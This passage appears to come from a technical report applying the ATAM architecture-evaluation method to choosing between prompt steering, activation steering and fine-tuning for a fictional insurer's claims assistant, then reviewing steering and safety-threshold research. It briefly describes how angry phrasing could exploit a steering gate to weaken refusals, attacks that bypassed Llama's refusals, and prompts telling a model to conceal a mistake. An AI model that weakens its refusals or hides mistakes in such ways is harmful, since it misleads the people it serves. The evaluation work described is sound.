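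Kazman and colleagues also ask for scenarios about the future. Growth scenarios cover changes the organization expects, such as a new model version. Exploratory scenarios cover extreme changes, such as a storm that brings ten times the usual number of claims overnight.

### A utility tree for the claims assistant

The root of a utility tree is the overall goodness of the system. It branches into qualities, then into narrower qualities, and ends in scenarios that are specific enough to test. The group gives each scenario one rank for its importance to the system's success and another for how difficult it will be to achieve. The SEI team preferred high, medium and low to a numerical scale because stakeholders couldn't make finer distinctions reliably. The insurer's tree might look like this, written as a table:

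| Quality | Narrower quality | Scenario | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Proper refusal | The assistant declines at least 98% of prohibited requests | High | High |
| Safety | Wrongful refusal | The assistant declines at most 5% of legitimate lookalikes | Medium | Medium |
| Helpfulness | Correct resolution | The assistant resolves at least 85% of claims questions | High | Medium |
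| Tone | Courteous and plain | At least 90% of replies to upset policyholders are both | Medium | Medium |
| Changeability | New model version | Engineers rebuild the vector and rerun the tests in three working days | Medium | High |
| Speed | Normal load | A reply begins within two seconds | Medium | Low |

Proper refusal ranks high on both scales, so the evaluators would spend most of their time on it. They might spend none on the speed requirement, which the engineers expect to meet easily. Tone is rated only medium for importance because annoying a customer with a curt reply is less serious than giving a wrong answer that can make them lose a claim.

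The ranks show where to look first, but not how much of one requirement to give up for another. People who agree that refusals matter more than tone may still disagree about whether to accept one more piece of prohibited advice in return for a hundred more courteous replies.

### Comparing three designs

In step 6, the evaluators could compare prompt steering, activation steering and fine-tuning on the scenarios where they are most likely to differ. At this stage the entries are concerns to investigate, not results.

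| Scenario | Prompt steering | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous and plain replies | The model may follow the instruction unevenly | A vector for courtesy may do nothing for plainness | The training examples must show both |
| Correct resolution | Tone instructions may compete with instructions about claims | Too much strength may lead to invented facts | Courteous but wrong examples would teach errors |
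| Proper refusal | The prompt can repeat the prohibitions beside the tone instruction | The vector may weaken refusals that nobody thought to test | Examples of eager help may weaken refusals |
| New model version | Rerun the tests and revise the text | Rebuild the vector and search again for a layer and strength | Train again, then rerun the tests |

The evaluators would record some of these concerns as risks. In ATAM, a risk is a decision that may cause trouble, or an important decision that nobody has made yet. For instance, the insurer may not have decided whether application developers can change α for individual requests. A non-risk is a sound decision that depends on stated assumptions, such as "two seconds is achievable as long as traffic stays below 50 chats at a time". If traffic doubles, the team has to justify the decision again.

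Prompt steering needs no new software and is the easiest method to adapt to a new model, so it makes sense for the insurer to try it first. Suppose that with the best prompt its staff can write, only 70 percent of replies are both courteous and plain. The insurer then adds a steering vector.

### Choosing the steering strength

The insurer tests the assistant at four strengths. The figures are invented, and wrongful refusals are assumed to stay below 5 percent throughout.

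| Strength | Tone (at least 90%) | Correct resolution (at least 85%) | Proper refusal (at least 98%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 70% | 90% | 99% | Fails on tone |
| α = 2 | 86% | 89% | 98.5% | Fails on tone |
| α = 4 | 95% | 84% | 96% | Fails on resolution and refusal |
| α = 6 | 97% | 70% | 90% | Fails on resolution and refusal |

None of the four settings meets all three thresholds. Strength is a sensitivity point for all three qualities. It is also a tradeoff point because tone improves while the other two get worse.

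Correct resolution also falls faster as α increases, while tone improves less. Going from α = 0 to α = 2 raises tone by 16 points and lowers correct resolution by one. The next step raises tone by 9 points and lowers correct resolution by 5, and the last raises tone by 2 and lowers correct resolution by 14. These losses make α = 6 a poor choice, although an engineer who measured only tone would rate it the best setting.

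The insurer should also check the gap between α = 2 and α = 4. If the results changed linearly between those settings, tone would reach 90 percent at about α = 2.9, but proper refusal would fall below 98 percent at α = 2.4. Correct resolution would meet its requirement until α = 3.6. On this assumption, the conflict is between tone and safety, even though the loss of accuracy stands out more in the table. The true curves may bend, so tests at 2.5 and 3 would be worth running. They would need many prohibited requests, because a score of 98.5 percent on 400 requests means six failures, only two fewer than the threshold allows.

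*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a rule for choosing a strength from measurements like these. The researchers first fixed the layer that best produced the desired behavior, then measured how each strength affected scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each test, they estimated the change in accuracy with a 95 percent confidence range. A strength qualified only if the lower end of that range stayed within a loss limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on all three tests. For example, a measured loss of 2 points, plus or minus 2, would fail a 3-point limit because the loss could be as large as 4 points. If no strength was both useful and within the limit, the rule kept the unsteered model.

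The insurer could apply the same rule to its own tests, using its thresholds for resolution and refusal as the limits. Ignoring sampling error, it would select α = 2, the most courteous setting in the table that meets both thresholds. But the tone result at that setting, 86 percent, still falls short of the requirement. The rule finds only the best available compromise, so somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough. The rule also fixes the layer before considering capability, so it could miss a layer with a better tradeoff.

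### What to do when no setting passes

In Kazman and colleagues' method, a team that finds a problem changes the design, the models used to analyze it or the requirements, and then repeats the steps. Testing more steering strengths improves the analysis. If the insurer still finds no setting that passes, it has four main choices.

The insurer can relax a requirement. Lowering the tone threshold from 90 to 86 percent would allow α = 2, but about 140 of every 1,000 replies to upset policyholders would then be curt or unclear, instead of the 100 it had planned to accept. Deploying α = 4 would mean relaxing two requirements that the utility tree ranks high. If the assistant received 100 requests for prohibited advice a month, it would give that advice about four times instead of the permitted two.

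The insurer could instead steer selectively, adding the vector only to conversations that need it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a gate of this kind for safety steering. It measures how closely a message's activations align with the model's direction for refusal, and leaves the model unchanged when the average alignment is zero or below. The insurer might build a gate that detects upset policyholders and apply α = 4 only to them. Suppose that 40 percent of claims questions come from upset people, that the gate recognizes every one, and that the scores in the table hold for calm and upset customers alike. Correct resolution would then be

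0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 84% = 87.6%,

which passes, and tone for upset policyholders would stay at 95 percent. However, the average hides the fact that upset policyholders get correct answers only 84 percent of the time. If 40 percent of prohibited requests also sound upset, proper refusal comes to 97.8 percent, just short of the threshold. Worse, anyone who discovered that angry messages weaken the refusals could write angrily every time and bring the figure down to 96 percent. A second gate could turn the vector off for suspicious requests, but it would make mistakes of its own and need its own tests.

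Changing the prompt takes less work. If a better prompt raised tone by five points at α = 2 without affecting anything else, the assistant would pass with 91 percent. The prompt and the vector may interact, so the insurer has to test them together as a new operating point instead of measuring the new prompt alone and adding the vector's effect.

Fine-tuning the model, the remaining choice, wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model for business use, describes a similar problem in training. Examples that teach a model to refuse can also teach it to refuse too much, so Cohere added harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones in wording and structure. It kept the two kinds of data separate so it could change the balance between training stages. For a fine-tuned claims assistant, the mix of training examples would become the tradeoff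 point, and trying another balance would take a new training run instead of a new value of α.

### Trade-offs measured in real systems

Most published measurements of adjustable systems concern refusals, where declining harmful requests conflicts with answering legitimate ones. Command A has two safety modes for business customers, and the deployer selects one in the preamble, a form of system prompt. In contextual mode, the model may give factual information about sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. In strict mode, it avoids these subjects and profanity entirely.

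For each mode, Cohere wrote one set of prompts that the model should always answer and another that it should always refuse. It reports the rate of wrongful refusals and an accuracy score, which is the average of the results on the two sets. We can calculate the rate of proper refusals from these figures, which for Command A in contextual mode is 2 × 75.4 − (100 − 8.3) = 59.1 percent. The table compares Command A with the models that Cohere considers its main competitors in each mode, all of which have since been superseded.

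| Mode | Model | Wrongful refusals | Accuracy | Proper refusals (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Command A | 8.3% | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| Contextual | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.6% | 60.9% | 25.4% |
| Contextual | Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.1% | 72.2% | 54.5% |
| Contextual | Mistral Large | 8.9% | 70.6% | 50.1% |
| Strict | Command A | 10.2% | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| Strict | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
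| Strict | GPT-4o | 10.4% | 86.9% | 84.2% |

In contextual mode, Llama wrongly refused less than half as often as Command A, but it also refused far fewer of the prompts it should have refused. Qwen and Mistral did worse than Command A on both measures. Command A and Llama are therefore on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure.

This frontier compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a deployer adjusts one model. The rise from 59 to 85 percent also doesn't measure the effect of switching Command A to strict mode, because each mode has its own prompts. Cohere built its set of legitimate prompts by looking for weaknesses in one of its earlier models, which made the set especially hard for Command A. Still, a vendor's "strict" setting may not meet a deployer's 98 percent threshold.

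A safeguard with only two settings offers only two compromises between missed harm and false alarms. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform for filtering unsafe content, argues for a continuous threshold that lets each deployer choose its own balance. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents SafeNudge, a safeguard with such a threshold. SafeNudge scores an answer for danger as the model writes it, and redirects the model if the score exceeds a threshold, τ. It flagged most dangerous answers when τ was below about 0.8, and left most ordinary ones alone when τ was above about 0.2. The researchers suggest that deployers may find the settings in between acceptable.

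They then simulated attacks that had already got past Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. SafeNudge reduced unsafe answers from 55.4 to 25.0 percent, while the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The researchers consider this loss reasonable, but a company that allowed a loss of at most two percentage points would have to reject SafeNudge. The benefit was smaller on an "uncensored" version of the same Llama model, where unsafe answers fell from 82.7 to 72.3 percent.

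A deployer has to choose the threshold by testing the complete system. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of another adjustable filter, the best threshold for sorting harmful prompts from harmless ones was 0.60, while the best for the system's final decisions was 0.74. The two results use slightly different scores, so the gap is approximate. The threshold's effect also depended strongly on which harmful prompts were tested.

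A threshold is a sensitivity point in some systems but not in others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, compared three safeguard models. The two trained specifically as safeguards did best with a threshold near 0.1, far below the customary 0.5. Changing the threshold hardly affected the third, Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, which tended to flag too much at every setting.

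### How well ATAM fits a steered model

No one appears to have published an ATAM evaluation of a steered model, so the case for using the method here rests on its use with ordinary software. Recent research has instead used language models as evaluators in ATAM. In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft Copilot the ATAM exercises of seven groups of students. It listed more trade-offs than the students in every case, including some involving cost and usability, which the students had been told to ignore. The researchers did not establish how many of the extra trade-offs were real. The insurer could use a model in this way to suggest scenarios, but a longer list is not necessarily a better analysis.

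ATAM fits the insurer's case least well in its approach to prediction. Architects use ATAM early, often before there is anything to run, and Kazman and colleagues state that they are not trying to predict exactly how a system will perform. The insurer already has a model that it can run at any strength, so it has little reason to ask a panel of experts what α = 4 would do when it can measure the effect.

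Experts might also guess badly, because a model's response to steering strength can be irregular, though it is sometimes smooth. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy on two reasoning tests rose and then fell steadily as α went from 0 to 0.5. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a roughly single-peaked curve. Its researchers sometimes rejected the best-scoring strength because it did worse in their checks for side effects, which is the same kind of trade-off the insurer makes.

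Other work gives less reason to assume the curve is smooth. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also notes that vectors sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect, and *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best steering direction differed between regions of a model's activation space. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe capability losses with Goodfire's automatic steering tool but tested only one steering strength. It recommends measuring the full trade-off curve before drawing conclusions about practical use.

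ATAM also takes considerable resources, and *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026) attributes its limited use in industry to this. The paper notes that getting all the stakeholders together often doesn't suit teams that release software frequently. A full evaluation can take three days, which would be too long to repeat for every change in α. In *Evaluating an Architecture*, Bass, Clements and Kazman compare evaluation to an insurance policy and include a lightweight version. The insurer might do a full evaluation before the first launch and, for later changes, only review the utility tree against new measurements.

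The 1998 version of ATAM suits the choice of steering strength better than the more widely known nine-step version. Its analysts varied one part of a design at a time, calculated the effect on each quality, and marked the parts with large effects. The insurer can do the same with α, the layer and the prompt, using test results instead of calculations.

Measurement can't replace the rest of the method. A curve shows how much refusal behavior worsens as tone improves, but not whether the claims manager and the compliance lawyer accept that tradeoff. The insurer also has curves only for the qualities somebody thought to measure, so it would have none for a kind reply that sounds like a promise to pay if nobody had raised that scenario. Growth scenarios need judgment too, because the insurer can't test a model version that doesn't exist yet.

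The record of non-risks may be the most useful part of the analysis once the assistant is running. Suppose the insurer lowers its tone threshold and approves α = 2. It could record as a non-risk that this strength is acceptable as long as the rest of the operating point stays fixed and prohibited requests remain about as common and as well disguised as they were in the test. An engineer can check both assumptions later, and if either fails, the team has to justify the approval again.

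## Experiments on whether steering delivers the requested behavior

Several research groups have measured trade-off curves like the fictional one for the insurer. Most of these groups compare activation steering with prompt steering, which is easier to try first.

### Behavior gained and quality lost

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It applies a test suite called SteerScope to 19 activation methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, all on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Twelve of the suite's 15 metrics measure what steering does to the model's answers, and the other three concern training data and transfer to other languages.

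One of the twelve scores measures the target behavior. The researchers steered the model toward each of 500 concepts and had it answer ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer, giving it 0 if the concept was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The gain is the increase in this score over the unsteered model's score.

The other eleven metrics measure losses elsewhere. They cover fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. For each metric where higher is better, the researchers calculated

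loss = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

and they reversed the subtraction where lower is better. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, the loss is 0.2. If mathematics accuracy falls from 60 to 50 percent, the loss is 0.1. The overall cost is the plain average of the eleven losses.

A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for every token. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the target score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven metrics. On the smaller model, it raised the score by 1.20 points with an average loss of 0.11. An average loss of 0.12 could mean that every metric lost 12 points on a 100-point scale, or that three lost 44 points each and the others lost nothing. A company therefore needs to see the separate scores.

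On both models, no activation method beat prompt steering on the target without a larger average loss. The models expressed the concepts more strongly with A-PSR than with prompts, but the average loss was also larger. A company that needed the stronger effect might accept that loss. Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 50 concepts on the 2-billion-parameter model, which shows the size of the differences. The gains and losses in this table are on the original scale from 0 to 2.

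| Method | Target gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The difference of averages, the standard way to compute a steering vector, did far worse than the other three methods. It gained a third as much as prompting on the target behavior and lost much more fluency. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target gain stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose to 0.61 and the loss of fluency to 0.58. An insurer with Spanish-speaking customers would miss these losses if it checked only for courtesy.

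The ranking depends partly on giving the eleven metrics equal weight, so the researchers drew a million random sets of weights and checked each time whether any other method beat prompting on both target and cost. When all combinations of weights were equally likely, no other method did so in at least 99.8 percent of draws. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, that share fell to 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. Another method could therefore beat prompting on both measures for a company that cares about only two or three qualities.

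The results are also limited as evidence about tone, because the instructions for writing the steering prompts call for content about the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". That builds in some loss of relevance, whereas a courteous tone doesn't have to displace the answer. Every single-layer method steered layer 20 in both models, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger. Searching for the best layer might have improved the simpler methods.

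The judge is another source of uncertainty. In an earlier study with the same judge and scoring instructions, its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.58, and people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with one another, but people agreed only moderately on whether an answer expressed a concept.

### What a change of manner does to accuracy

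*Mind the Performance Gap* used Goodfire's Auto Steer to test traits closer to those a company would ask for, such as empathy, concision and professionalism. A user describes a behavior in ordinary language, and the tool generates contrasting examples, searches a learned dictionary of the model's activations for the features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature.

The researchers combined 14 traits with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, taking three questions from each of its 57 subjects. Two Llama models had to write out their reasoning before answering, which gave them a chance to show the trait. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait and the coherence of each answer, both out of 5.

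| Model and method | Trait | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

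Auto Steer produced more of the requested behavior than the prompt did on both models, but it lowered average accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger. Accuracy varied widely between traits. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "concise", accuracy was still 61 percent. When it made the model "educational", accuracy fell to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A company might well request an educational, accessible manner for a help service and judge the result by its tone, which would not reveal the loss of accuracy.

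The prompt looks safe in this table partly because it had so little effect. It raised the trait score on the 70B model by only 0.02 points, so it was unlikely to harm accuracy. Some traits had little room to improve, since unsteered answers to academic questions already scored 4.9 for professionalism. But humor and empathy had plenty of room, because they started near the bottom of the scale. The study's prompt was too weak and its vector too strong, so an insurer would want to try a better version of each.

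Formatting may also explain some of the lost accuracy, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the tag marking its choice. Most of these answers were also incoherent, so a more lenient rule would probably not have counted many more as correct. A fairer objection is that nobody needs an emotional answer to an algebra question. The researchers reply that companies often ask for a manner that the task doesn't call for, such as empathy in a medical explanation.

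Using the prompt and Auto Steer together produced the strongest behavior on the 8B model, but on the 70B model the combination produced weaker behavior than Auto Steer alone. The separate effects of the two methods should therefore not be assumed to add up.

### General requests and detailed style guides

A company's tone requirement is often a long style guide. It may ask for warmth in general, describe how to deliver bad news, and list words that staff must use or avoid. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that separates such requests into three levels.

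- **Level 1, what to express:** for example, high enthusiasm.
- **Level 2, how to express it:** for example, celebratory emphasis in place of neutral praise.
- **Level 3, the exact wording:** for example, the word "hooray".

The benchmark has 72 requests, eight at each of three levels for language features, personality and sentiment. Each request has 70 pairs of answers for building a steering vector and 30 questions for testing it. GPT-4.1-mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for showing the requested behavior, following the user's instruction and fluency. The researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. An answer that scores 4, 4 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

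The table gives the combined scores, averaged here over the three kinds of request and the three models tested (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt steering | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
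| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Prompting scored near 3 at every level. The two activation methods did about as well at level 1 and slightly worse at level 2. At level 3, the difference-of-averages vector scored hardly better than no steering, while RePS kept part of its effect. Increasing the steering strength didn't reliably help with detailed requests, even when it damaged the rest of the answer.

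For the insurer, "be warm" is a level 1 request, "acknowledge the loss before giving the decision" is level 2, and "write 'claims team', never 'adjusters'" is level 3. On this evidence, a steering vector might make replies warmer but would probably not enforce the vocabulary rules. The insurer should put those rules in the prompt or check each reply with ordinary software before sending it. Vocabulary rules are also the easiest to verify, because a text search can find a forbidden word without a judge model. The insurer should therefore score general tone and exact wording separately.

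*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found a similar limit with A-PSR, a steering method trained to imitate a successful prompt's effect on a model's activations. A-PSR compared favorably with prompting at expressing concepts and personas. But prompting did better on IFEval, a test of instructions precise enough for a program to check, because some of the instructions were too complex for a single direction to represent.

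SteerEval tested one request at a time in single-turn conversations. A real style guide contains dozens of rules, and a model given all of them in a long prompt may not follow them as reliably as these scores suggest.

### Which traits respond to steering

Factors other than detail also determine whether a vector works. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from double spacing to sounding like Marie Curie. They built each vector from 200 examples by taking the difference of averages, and used GPT-4.1 to score the results from 0 to 100.

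| Kind of behavior | Activation steering | Prompt steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as flattery and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works for dispositions the model already has, but works poorly for identities that depend on facts, such as the details of Curie's life. If they are right, courtesy is a better candidate for a steering vector than "answer like an experienced claims handler", which depends on knowing what claims handlers know. However, when they varied the steering strength in another experiment in the same paper, personas and formatting reached the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower. Their explanation is plausible, but an insurer should still run its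 own test of courtesy steering, even though courtesy is a disposition.

Steering made answers less relevant and coherent even where the trait score was high. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with about 80 with prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages may include steering strengths that no company would deploy, because as strength increased, trait scores typically peaked at a moderate strength and then fell, while relevance and coherence dropped steadily.

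Across the 50 behaviors, the separation between positive and negative examples in the model's activations had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.05), so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a steering vector will work. Collecting more examples did help, at least for the vegan persona, where a larger set allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

A steering vector that produces its intended behavior usually changes others too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviors on two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each model toward every behavior that had a working vector, at five strengths, which produced about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviors. On average, steering one behavior significantly changed between 22 and 33 others.

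Most of the changes were modest. A typical significant change totaled 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale across the full range of strengths at which the text stayed readable. Random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the vectors rather than from disturbance in general.

Many vectors made the model either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Length alone explained at most 19 percent of the effects. The insurer's courtesy vector might therefore produce kind replies that explain too much to count as plain.

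Steering toward one behavior can increase a second behavior even when steering toward the second decreases the first. On the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers sometimes compare the directions of two vectors to guess whether they will interfere, but this comparison gives the same prediction whichever vector is applied, so it must be wrong in one of these cases. Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast, which estimates how a vector's effect spreads through the later layers. For the larger side effects it flagged, it correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease 68 to 78 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to help the insurer decide what to test first, but the insurer still needs to run the tests.

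### How precisely prompts work

Prompting did well in these comparisons, but only relative to activation steering. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely prompted models follow a request and what else they change. The models rewrote passages from news articles, novels, social media posts and plot summaries, following instructions such as "make this slightly more formal".

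The researchers used formulas to score each text for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. Each text and the user's goal are therefore points in a four-dimensional space, and the steering error is the distance between the goal and the model's rewrite. This error has two parts. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite overshoots or falls short of the goal in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. The side effect, which the researchers call orthogonality, is the share of the model's movement from the original text that is perpendicular to the requested direction.

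Suppose the insurer has a letter with a reading difficulty of 0.7 and a formality of 0.6. It wants to reduce the difficulty to 0.4 without changing the formality. The model returns a letter with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.4.

- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22.
- The difficulty fell by 0.2 instead of 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33.
- The model moved √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 in all, of which 0.2 was sideways, so the side effect is 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

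The letter is easier to read, but its formality has dropped as much as its difficulty. This is roughly typical of Chang and colleagues' results. Among the Llama models they tested, Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest median side effect, at 0.72. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing the four levels at random. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, but not much better at leaving other qualities of the text unchanged. The same was true of the GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Most requests in this test asked for three changes at once, so getting the balance between them wrong also counted as a side effect.

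The models had more trouble with combinations of traits that are rare in ordinary writing. Difficult texts tend to be formal, and when users asked only for a more difficult text, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.40 when the request followed this pattern and 0.54 when it did not. An insurer that wants its letters to be both plain and formal is requesting one of the combinations that the models handle less well.

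A prompt with more specific instructions and no warning against changing anything else reduced Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44, but its side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request worked better. With four attempts, this small model had a lower steering error than GPT-4.1 had with one. The insurer could do the same for letters if it had a formula or a judge that could choose between drafts, but it would pay for four drafts of each letter. Further attempts helped less, with each doubling reducing the median error by at most 0.03.

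Fine-tuning the 8B model on a simpler version of the task, limited to difficulty and formality, cut its average steering error from 0.30 to 0.12. The average side effect didn't improve, going from 0.15 to 0.16. The original model's average was low partly because it returned the text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which avoids side effects but doesn't make the requested change.

Chang and colleagues' results show that an organization can't assume a prompt changes only what it mentions. They did not test activation steering, so their results don't show that a steering vector would do better.

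### Steering that keeps answers coherent

The best results for activation steering come from methods that intervene less. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt telling it to be dismissive toward people in distress, and tried to restore compassion in its responses with a steering vector. In a second test, the prompt told the model to conceal a mistake it had made, and they used a vector to push its responses toward honesty.

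They compared the usual method, which adds the same vector to every token, with two that steer selectively. Both measure how far each token's activation lies along the compassionate direction, a number called its projection. If the projection is above a boundary learned from examples, they leave the token alone. If it is below, one method moves it to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary by the rule

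new projection = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

where ρ is the token's projection, m is the boundary and α is the strength. With a boundary of 10 and α = 1, a token at 9 moves to 11 and a token at 4 moves to 16, while a token at 12 stays where it is. The correction is largest where the model has strayed furthest.

A judge model scored the trait and the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100.

| System prompt and steering | Compassion | Coherence | Honesty | Coherence |
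|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 81 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 25 | 88 | 24 | 94 |
| Bad prompt, same vector for every token | 78 | 87 | 75 | 89 |
| Bad prompt, moved to target | 75 | 91 | 77 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, reflected | 71 | 95 | 62 | 89 |

The reflecting method recovered most of the compassion with no loss of coherence. On the same 70B model, Auto Steer had cut coherence from 4.95 to 3.89 out of 5. The two studies used different tasks and scales, but the contrast suggests that steering doesn't have to damage coherence severely. Herbster and colleagues credit the quality of their examples and a search over all 80 layers. They also chose settings that gave high trait scores and kept coherence to at least 90 percent of the good prompt's, whereas the Auto Steer study used whatever the tool produced.

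Differences between the methods grew in longer conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, all three methods kept the model compassionate, but coherence declined with the one that applied the same vector to every token. That method also caused the most repetition and, at higher strengths, lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The insurer's multi-turn tests could catch these problems, which single-question tests would miss.

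Selective steering also harmed general ability less than adding the same vector everywhere, which reduced scores on all three capability tests. Reflection preserved the scores best, and the target method did nearly as well except when steering Llama toward honesty. In that case, many ordinary questions produced activations near or below the boundary, so the method changed answers that had nothing wrong with them.

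However, a good system prompt with no steering scored highest on both traits. A company that writes its own prompt has no reason to start with a dismissive one, so for tone alone this experiment favors the prompt. The vector is more useful where the prompt can't be trusted, for example if the insurer lets application developers write their own prompts. It may also do more than undo bad instructions, since the two selective methods raised Llama's score on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, from 54 percent to 81 and 76 percent.

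Another way to intervene less is to stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue unsteered. They reasoned that a prompt works in much the same way, influencing the answer from the start without further intervention. On four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved general ability better.

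Prompting performed well on the politeness task, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to the insurer's requirement. Steering did better when the researchers wanted a plain-text answer to a mathematics problem. The models usually put such answers in a box, so the instruction had to override that default. This suggests that steering might be worth the trouble for tone if the insurer's model has a similar default, such as opening every reply with an apology regardless of the prompt.

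Zhu and Zhu recommend steering only briefly, while Herbster and colleagues argue for correction throughout the answer. The right choice may depend on whether something continues to counteract the steering. For example, a hostile system prompt influences every token, so the effect of a single early correction could wear off. No one has compared the two approaches under the same conditions.

### How far small, older models limit the conclusions

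SteerScope, SteerEval, the Auto Steer study and the study of 50 behaviors all used models released in 2024, and only the Auto Steer study steered any model with more than 9 billion parameters. Companies can now download much more capable models, so the studies' exact figures are unlikely to hold for a new deployment.

Larger models appear to be more robust to steering in some respects. Auto Steer reduced the 70B Llama model's accuracy by about two thirds as much as the 8B model's, and its coherence by less than half as much. In SteerScope, though, A-PSR's average loss was nearly the same on the 9B model as on the 2B model, and in Chang and colleagues' tests, larger prompted models were better at reaching the goal but not much better at avoiding side effects. A larger model may tolerate steering better, but a company can't estimate its loss by scaling down a figure published for a smaller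 one.

Some work on newer models supports the older findings. Ong and colleagues found widespread side effects on Gemma 3. Zhu and Zhu found that prompting did well on politeness with Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Herbster and colleagues repeated their main tests on Qwen3.6 27B and again recovered the suppressed traits.

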